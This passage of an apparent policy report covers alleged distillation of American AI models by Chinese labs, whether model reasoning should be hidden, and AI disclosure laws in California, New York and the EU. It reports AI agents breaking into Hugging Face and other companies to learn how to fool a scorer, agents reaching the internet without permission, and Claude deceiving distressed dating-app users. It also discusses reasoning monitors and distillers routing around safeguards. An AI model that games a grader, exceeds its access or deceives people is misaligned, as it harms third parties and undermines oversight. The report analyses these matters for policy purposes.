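It is less clear how close the student gets to its teacher. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites research in which students matched or sometimes beat their teachers at a fraction of the cost. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The result probably depends a lot on how good the student was to begin with.

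### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a huge scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three of them of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. By September it had accused seven:

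| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
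| SenseTime | – | No count (bought transcripts from resellers) |

If an exchange cost five cents on average, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, which is tiny compared with what American developers spend on research. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models.

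OpenAI reported a smaller campaign: on 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI attributed a core group of these accounts to people associated with Moonshot. But Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link, and it didn't reveal how many of the attempts succeeded.

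The American government has sided with the developers. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had just beaten several leading American models in programming tests. In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

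Moonshot has denied making K3 by distillation. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain their progress.

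Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' own logs. Publishing the logs would expose customers' conversations and show distillers how the companies catch them. Some evidence about K3 is public, though. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the model sometimes introduces itself as Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written. But the web contains a lot of such text, so it needn't have come from an organised campaign. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers said evidence of distillation was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

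Even accurate counts would show only what a laboratory collected, not how much its models improved as a result. In 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This is indirect evidence that distillation helps, since ByteDance seems to have thought the advantage was real.

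Stopping distillation at one company may also just move it to another. Anthropic estimated early on that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources then claimed in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody has published logs or training data to confirm the claim.

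### Learning from other people's work

The Chinese ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, and it has a point. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of text and code, mostly without asking the people who wrote it. When writers and publishers sued, the companies generally answered that a model learns from a book and doesn't simply copy it. If that defense is sound, training another model on Claude's answers isn't stealing Claude. LawAI, a research institute, rejects the word "theft" for similar reasons: the distiller never gets access to the model's internals, and can't copy the parts that copyright might protect, such as software code.

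The developers can reply that distillers lied to get access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen account keys, whereas most of the web pages that developers trained on were open to anyone. That is a good reason to punish the fraud, but a court could do so without deciding that a developer owns whatever others learn from its model.

Developers also complain that a distilled model competes with the original. Novelists and newspapers make the same complaint about the developers' own models, and it's hard to see why the law should recognize only one group's complaint. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that American companies should stop the hacking, but objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and ordinary businesses need.

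The double standard weakens the developers' claim to compensation much more than their warnings about danger. If someone used a distilled model to attack a hospital, the harm to patients would be the same whether or not the original developer had paid for its training text.

### Should users see a model's reasoning?

Most developers of closed models show users only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's September report gives a good reason to show all of it. An app studio in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, with instructions never to admit that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning plainly showed the harm, but its reply stayed in character. Someone who read only the replies would probably not have noticed the harm.

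Businesses that run agents have the same interest. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning text is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that customers already pay for it. He concedes that the text isn't always reliable. The monitors that OpenAI left switched off before the Hugging Face break-in read this kind of text, but a developer can run such monitors without showing the text to customers.

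The argument for hiding a model's reasoning is that a student model can learn much more from it than from answers alone. A student that sees 17 × 23 worked out as 17 × 20 + 17 × 3 learns a method as well as the answer, 391. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of this effect, which started from identical copies of one student model. Some copies learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning on programming and defensive security tasks. Others learned from the answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that a customer would see.

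After the initial training, the students that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, they stayed ahead only with the most computing power that OpenAI tested and fell behind with less. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that summaries give a developer only limited protection. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably slows a rival down, but it doesn't stop one.

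When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it gave both safety and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor that reasoning, and worried that training a model to make its reasoning presentable would teach it to conceal things. This is a serious argument, because a developer whose customers could read all the reasoning would be under pressure to train the model that way.

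*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) explores a compromise in which the developer shows the reasoning but rewrites it so that another model trained on it learns less. But a reader can't be sure that a rewritten or summarized version keeps every sign of trouble. An auditor with no model to train could read the original.

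OpenAI is getting better at keeping its models' reasoning hidden. In its own tests, simulated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders who want to use reasoning to spot misbehaviour will increasingly depend on what developers choose to show them.

### Losing money and spreading danger

OpenAI and Anthropic both present distillation as a threat to the public as well as to their businesses. Sometimes keeping a secret protects only the business or only the public. A method that halved the cost of running a chatbot would be very valuable to a rival, but it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A trick that gets round a model's refusals could be very dangerous, even though it is nearly worthless to a rival. Secrecy protects both the business and the public when it covers the weights of a model that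 is very good at breaking into networks, or reasoning text that would teach another model to do it.

One way to tell whether a secret protects the public or the developer's commercial position is to ask whether the developer would keep it if it had no competitors. Anthropic's protections against hacking pass this test. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Fable's safeguards would also have been worth having against criminals who don't compete with Anthropic.

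OpenAI's terms of service generally forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing products, and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. The companies may be entitled to set such terms, but the terms are commercial rules rather than safety rules, because they apply equally to a rival with excellent safeguards and a careless one.

A company can reasonably hide a dangerous test result from the public, but the danger is a poor reason to hide it from a regulator, who could keep it confidential. The safety reason for secrecy weakens once anyone can download an equally capable model, while the commercial reason may last much longer.

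Safety and commercial motives are often mixed. In February Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. That may be right, but the restrictions also hold back Anthropic's competitors. When METR later assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would lose customers to faster rivals, and those rivals could also make the race more dangerous, so the explanation fits either motive. Only someone who had read the redacted passages could judge how much danger publishing them would have added.

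## What must developers disclose today, and what may they withhold?

Laws that require developers to publish safety documents also limit what developers can redact. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both rely mainly on publication and let developers redact their secrets. The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that developers give to a regulator in confidence.

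### What California makes developers publish

According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design and disclose their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. SB 53 itself doesn't set a level of safety that models have to reach.

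Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must follow the framework it publishes. It can change the framework, for example by withdrawing a promise like Anthropic's old commitment to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

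Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so outsiders may get no chance to object before the release.

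A developer does not need to produce a release report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, but late amendments removed that provision, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

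### The break-in that nobody had to report

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
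- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded this threshold wasn't met when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The public broadcaster KQED explains that SB 53 covers only incidents that hurt someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Officials might have argued that the agents were deceiving their developer when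 they attacked another company to learn how to fool a scorer, but they would still have had to show that this materially increased a catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident all require actual harm, so if a foreign government stole a model that could design pathogens, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't help much, because it applies only to what already counts as a critical safety incident. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories late in the process to incidents that actually cause harm.

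The later break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside the law, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told the site that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes an August post in which OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. This is a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill. A duty to monitor would not require developers to report what they find, and the Hugging Face case shows that both duties are needed.

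Even when a developer must report an incident, officials may not learn much. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. Journalists can't get the reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) adds that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. Under the statute, officials make that decision, and they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass a report on.

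### Employees who speak up

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

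The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their narrow coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed it. Legislators removed contractors, and the final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer who builds training environments notices agents reaching the internet without permission. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team who reported this, but the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

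Federal law gives immunity to people, including employees, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation, as Martinez notes in a business law review at American University. The immunity doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

### New York moves closer to California

New York's legislators passed a tougher bill in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, leaving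 them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. It also removed the audit requirement and the duty to provide unredacted protocols.

Much of the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word. The most obvious difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't always wait for its investigation to finish. But New York covers the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have brought the Hugging Face break-in to the state's attention. The act also has no special protection for whistleblowers.

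The more promising difference is DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and pay its costs. DIGIT can consider requiring more information than the act lists, including details after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks that companies submit. If DIGIT uses these powers well, it could restore some of what the amendment removed, without another vote. It hasn't had the chance yet, though the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

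### What a developer can black out

SB 53's redaction clause is short. A developer may remove passages from a document it publishes under the law where this is "necessary" to protect any of the following:

- its own trade secrets;
- its own cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

The developer may also remove anything that another federal or state law requires it to remove. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's clause is nearly identical.

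Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a hospital's network, and the model succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts by using a weakness that many hospitals haven't fixed. The developer can redact the weakness to protect public safety, and few people would object. It might also redact the testing procedure, with a note such as "evaluation method removed to protect trade secrets". If it also redacted the success rate as a trade secret, because rivals could use it to judge how capable the model is, readers would know only that the developer had run a test and didn't want to share the result.

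The redaction clause covers only published documents. Martinez infers that developers can't redact what they send only to the state, such as the summaries of internal risk. But nothing in SB 53 requires a developer to send the state an unredacted copy of its framework or release report. The developer keeps the redacted passages, and state officials may never see them.

A developer may not need to redact much, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. A company could leave the 14 successful attempts out of a summary and write that its tests found "some capability in network intrusion", without having to explain the omission as it would a redaction. The main limit is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

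### Hattingh's two remedies

In September 2025, Hattingh criticised the trade-secret exemptions in draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. He worried that a valid trade secret might also be the fact that the public most needs. He also worried that a company could claim trade secrecy for something it found embarrassing, because almost any valuable private information might qualify. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after somebody sues, so a doubtful claim would stand until then.

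He proposed a public-interest exception under which a developer couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety, and the law could exempt model weights outright. In the hospital example, the developer would probably have to publish the success rate and enough about the test to show it was fair, but not the weakness itself.

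He also proposed a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send them to the attorney general with its reasons. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend them or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version. American law already has similar procedures for hazardous chemicals, under which members of the public can also petition for a challenge.

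California signed SB 53 two weeks after Hattingh's article appeared, and neither it nor the final RAISE Act contains either remedy. His first worry therefore applies fully to both acts. His second needs some qualification, because both acts require a redaction to be necessary and let the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. A court could then reject a bad claim of secrecy. But the attorney general would have to become suspicious from a short note about a passage he hasn't read, and nobody else can sue a developer over a redaction under either act. Hattingh also noted that every draft except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted version. New York has since dropped that provision, so its final act is weaker on this point than the draft he criticised.

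He also worried that a blanket exemption would lead companies to expect secrecy, which could make stricter laws harder to defend under the Constitution. This problem could get worse the longer the exemptions stand.

The public-interest exception and the procedure would both improve the law. The procedure seems more urgent, because an exception does little good if the developer alone decides when it applies. But neither would cover information that a developer leaves out rather than redacts. If legislators adopted the exception and still asked only for summaries, developers would have a reason to write vaguer summaries and redact less. Legislators would also need to specify minimum content, such as the success rate in each main test.

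### What the developers say

Martinez notes that technology companies argue their safety protocols and precautions are competitive advantages. In a 2023 comment to the federal government, Anthropic warned that audits can expose trade secrets and private data. These are better arguments for withholding a new testing method than for withholding test results, which help a rival very little.

Developers also hold other companies' secrets, because they license data and evaluation tools under confidentiality agreements. SB 53's trade-secret ground for redaction covers only the developer's own secrets, so to redact a partner's, the developer would have to argue that another law requires it. Martinez warns that a developer could breach a contract by redacting too little or be fined for redacting too much. Clearer contracts would solve part of this problem. Hattingh's procedure would also help, since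 a developer could get an answer from the attorney general instead of guessing.

The overall burden looks modest. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says the companies covered by SB 53 were basically already doing what the law requires. This also suggests that the law may not have revealed much that companies weren't willing to publish anyway.

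### Europe files its documents in confidence

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information and give it to the authorities or to businesses that build on the model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers must also publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

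Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each new model's risks and safeguards. They publish summaries of these documents only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The code also covers more incidents than the American laws. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has five days to make a first report. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might well qualify, although it is less clear how the code applies when an unreleased model attacks an American company during a test.

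| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Safety framework** | Published with redactions | Published with redactions | Full version to the AI Office, summary published where needed |
| **Risks of a new model** | Summary published at release | Summary published at release | Full report to the AI Office, summary published where needed |
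| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which such a developer earns about every ten minutes, so the fine would have little effect on it. In California and New York, only large developers can be fined for breaking these disclosure rules. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but neither state's act sets a fine for failing to do so.

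Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* draws the same contrast between publication in California and disclosure to regulators in Europe, although California also keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential. Each approach has a drawback. In the hospital example, anyone in California could read that the developer had run the test, and outside researchers could point out that 40 attempts were too few. If the developer had blacked out the number, the researchers couldn't do this, and officials might not have seen the number either. In Europe, the AI Office could read everything, including the weakness, but the hospitals and researchers might see only a few sentences.

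The European approach therefore depends heavily on one office being competent and willing to act. That office works under political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine against Google under another law. A confidential file is also one more copy that hackers could steal. The Californian approach requires less trust in officials but more in the companies that hold the redacted passages.

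A government can require both a full copy for officials and a redacted one for the public, as New York's original bill roughly did. Companies that signed the European code already have to write an unredacted version for EU regulators, so sending something similar to California officials would take little extra work. But companies might reasonably worry about how well each additional office would protect it.

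### What disclosure has produced so far

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. Companies could earn one point for each of 100 items, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power was used and how people use the finished model. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the index added new questions and companies. IBM got 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14, and most of the big frontier developers scored in the middle. The scores predate SB 53, so they reflect voluntary disclosure and can't be used to judge whether the law has helped. A high score also doesn't mean that a company is careful. IBM has less to lose by being open because it doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

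The AI Office began using its powers within a month, sending its first requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th.) One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks about compliance. This suggests that many companies had ignored the duty to publish for a year, although a request is a preliminary step and doesn't establish a breach.

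The other set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received them. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. People outside the office may not learn what the companies answered unless it takes one of these steps.

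California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more loss-of-control incidents than it had reported publicly, which is the clearest sign in the state of how much developers can withhold. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The state's count will be much narrower than OpenAI's, because the report will contain only anonymised totals for incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. It could be nearly empty, since the break-ins of 2026 didn't qualify.

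## When does forced publication violate a firm's rights?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers redact their trade secrets, so no court has had to decide whether either state could force a developer to publish them. If a state removed that exemption, a developer could object that the state was taking its property without paying and was forcing it to speak. xAI has raised both objections against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data and has no exemption for trade secrets.

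### How a secret came to count as property

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A state can build a road across a farmer's field if it pays for the land, and a court will usually let the road go ahead as long as the farmer has some way to claim the money.

When a government publishes a trade secret, the owner can still use the information but can no longer keep it from rivals. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this loss can be a taking. It reasoned that trade secrets resemble other property in many ways. For example, a company can sell them or put them in a trust, and they pass to the bankruptcy trustee if the company goes bankrupt.

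*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) reports that scholars still argue about that decision. Patents may have less protection than trade secrets, since a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners can't bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. The 1984 decision matters more to AI developers than to most industries because AI developers rely so heavily on trade secrets.

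### Monsanto's pesticide data

American companies must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell it, and must submit studies of its effects. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. In 1978 Congress let the EPA use one company's studies when it considered a competitor's product, and publish data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto sued, and the Supreme Court divided its data by date:

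| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Would using or publishing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish data marked as trade secrets, or use them for a competitor, without permission | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto wasn't fully paid |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use and publish the data under the new rules | No |

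The promise decided the case because the Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted its studies. For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on a general law that punishes federal officials for leaking trade secrets. The Court held that companies that submitted data had no promise of secrecy under this law, and that pesticide makers should have expected more regulation. Justice O'Connor disagreed on this point. For data submitted from October 1978 on, Monsanto knew the terms in advance and could decide whether registration was worth the loss of secrecy.

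Even for the middle period, Monsanto couldn't block the new rules. A lower court had blocked them, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision because Monsanto could still be compensated. For up to 15 years after a company submitted data, the 1978 law required any competitor who relied on the data to offer to pay for it. If the companies couldn't agree on a price, an arbitrator would set one. Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it could claim any shortfall from the federal government.

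The same reasoning could make SB 53's redaction clause hard to withdraw. Suppose California repealed it in 2030. A developer that had designed a secret testing procedure in 2028 could argue that it had relied on the clause, much as Monsanto relied on the promise of 1972. Its argument would be weaker for a procedure it designed in 2031. The comparison isn't exact, because the clause lets a developer keep a secret to itself, whereas the EPA promised to protect secrets it already held.

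### The cigarette additives

Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the additives in each brand, in order of amount. State officials could publish a list if they found that publishing it could reduce risks to public health. The companies feared that competitors would use the lists to copy their brands.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication would be a taking whatever the state's purpose, because it would destroy all of a trade secret's value as property. This is the "total wipeout" rule, which the Supreme Court developed for regulations that leave land with no economic use. The other judge, who wrote the lead opinion, would have limited that rule to land. He instead weighed the companies'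 loss against the public benefit, and thought a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying valuable secrets.

Massachusetts relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the companies had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes in the state. The lead opinion rejected the comparison because all Massachusetts offered the companies in return was permission to keep selling a legal product. The law also had no procedure for paying them, and Musser says this is why the court struck down the whole statute. He knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire law for taking trade secrets.

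### Three imaginary mandates

The balancing test that the lead opinion used comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of the station, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owners could still run the station at a profit. Courts now weigh the following factors when a regulation reduces the value of property without wiping it out:

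- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner;
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure or is an ordinary regulation for the public good.

Suppose a state passed three laws, none with an exemption for trade secrets. The first requires a developer to publish a summary of its safety framework, the second a detailed testing procedure, and the third its full training method.

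A takings claim over the summary would almost certainly fail. The summary may contain no trade secrets. Rivals gain very little from it, large developers already publish such documents, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing what precautions a company plans to take.

The training method is at the other extreme. Publishing it could save rivals years of work, and developers have invested billions of dollars expecting to keep such methods secret. Officials could argue that publication would let outsiders spot dangerous practices, but competitors would get most of the benefit. A court would probably make the state pay compensation, which could be enormous.

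A court could rule either way on the testing procedure, depending on whether it compares the loss with the value of the procedure or of the whole company. Suppose the procedure cost $4 million to design and the company is worth $50 billion. Publication would destroy most of the procedure's value, but at most 0.008% of the company's. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court considered the whole site, not just the air above the station, but it isn't clear how to apply this to secrets, which have no obvious boundaries. The developer would probably stress that other laws had let it redact similar material. The state would reply that nobody can judge a safety test without knowing how it works.

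On the total-wipeout view, the state would have to pay for both the testing procedure and the training method, because each loses its secrecy completely. But only one judge in *Philip Morris* took that view, and according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), no company is known to have won a trade-secret case with that argument.

### The right not to speak

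A developer could also object under the First Amendment, which protects a decision to stay silent as well as a decision to speak. This protection generally applies to companies and to plain statements of fact. A state could therefore lose on this objection even if it offered to pay for the developer's secret. Redaction doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the developer still has to publish the rest of the document.

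The standard a court applies largely determines how hard a disclosure law is to defend. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Commercial speech gets less protection. The usual standard, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires that the law directly advance a substantial public interest and interfere with speech no more than necessary.

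Courts apply an even more lenient standard to some factual disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require a warning about the costs because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own service. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Most warnings and labels would pass this test easily. Judges disagree about whether the test applies when nobody has published a misleading advertisement.

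### xAI against California

Under AB 2013, developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The judge's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, lists twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the data;
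- the number of data points, which may be a range;
- whether the data include personal information or material under copyright;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when it collected the data and first used them.

The law took effect in January 2026 but covers models released since January 2022. It has no revenue threshold.

xAI sued in December 2025. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that models differ largely because companies train them on different data. Many developers might take legal material from court websites, for example, while one of them also uses a less obvious source that makes its model better at law. If it had to name that source, rivals would get the same material. The size of a dataset would help them to see what they lacked, and the cleaning process would show which data a competitor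 thought most useful.

These advantages are real if a company has to be specific, but a description like "text from public legal websites" would tell a rival almost nothing. xAI had already posted a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It sued because California might decide the summary wasn't detailed enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had also posted summaries, as Mondaq reports, apparently without difficulty.

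xAI's argument about expectations has a similar weakness. It started work in the spring of 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and says it relied on the state and federal laws that protect trade secrets. Monsanto made much the same argument about its earliest data and lost, because a general law against leaks wasn't a promise. Hattingh adds that high-level summaries of training data were too new for anyone to have a settled expectation about them. Still, Monsanto had given its data to the government voluntarily, and xAI hadn't. A developer also can't avoid disclosure by withdrawing a model that it released in 2023, which makes it harder for California to argue that disclosure is simply the price of doing business there.

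On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI hadn't identified a unique source or a cleaning method that it would have to reveal. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he also noted that a company can sue for compensation if a taking occurs. A developer that brings specific evidence might well do better, and courts often let companies submit such evidence under seal to keep their secrets out of public filings.

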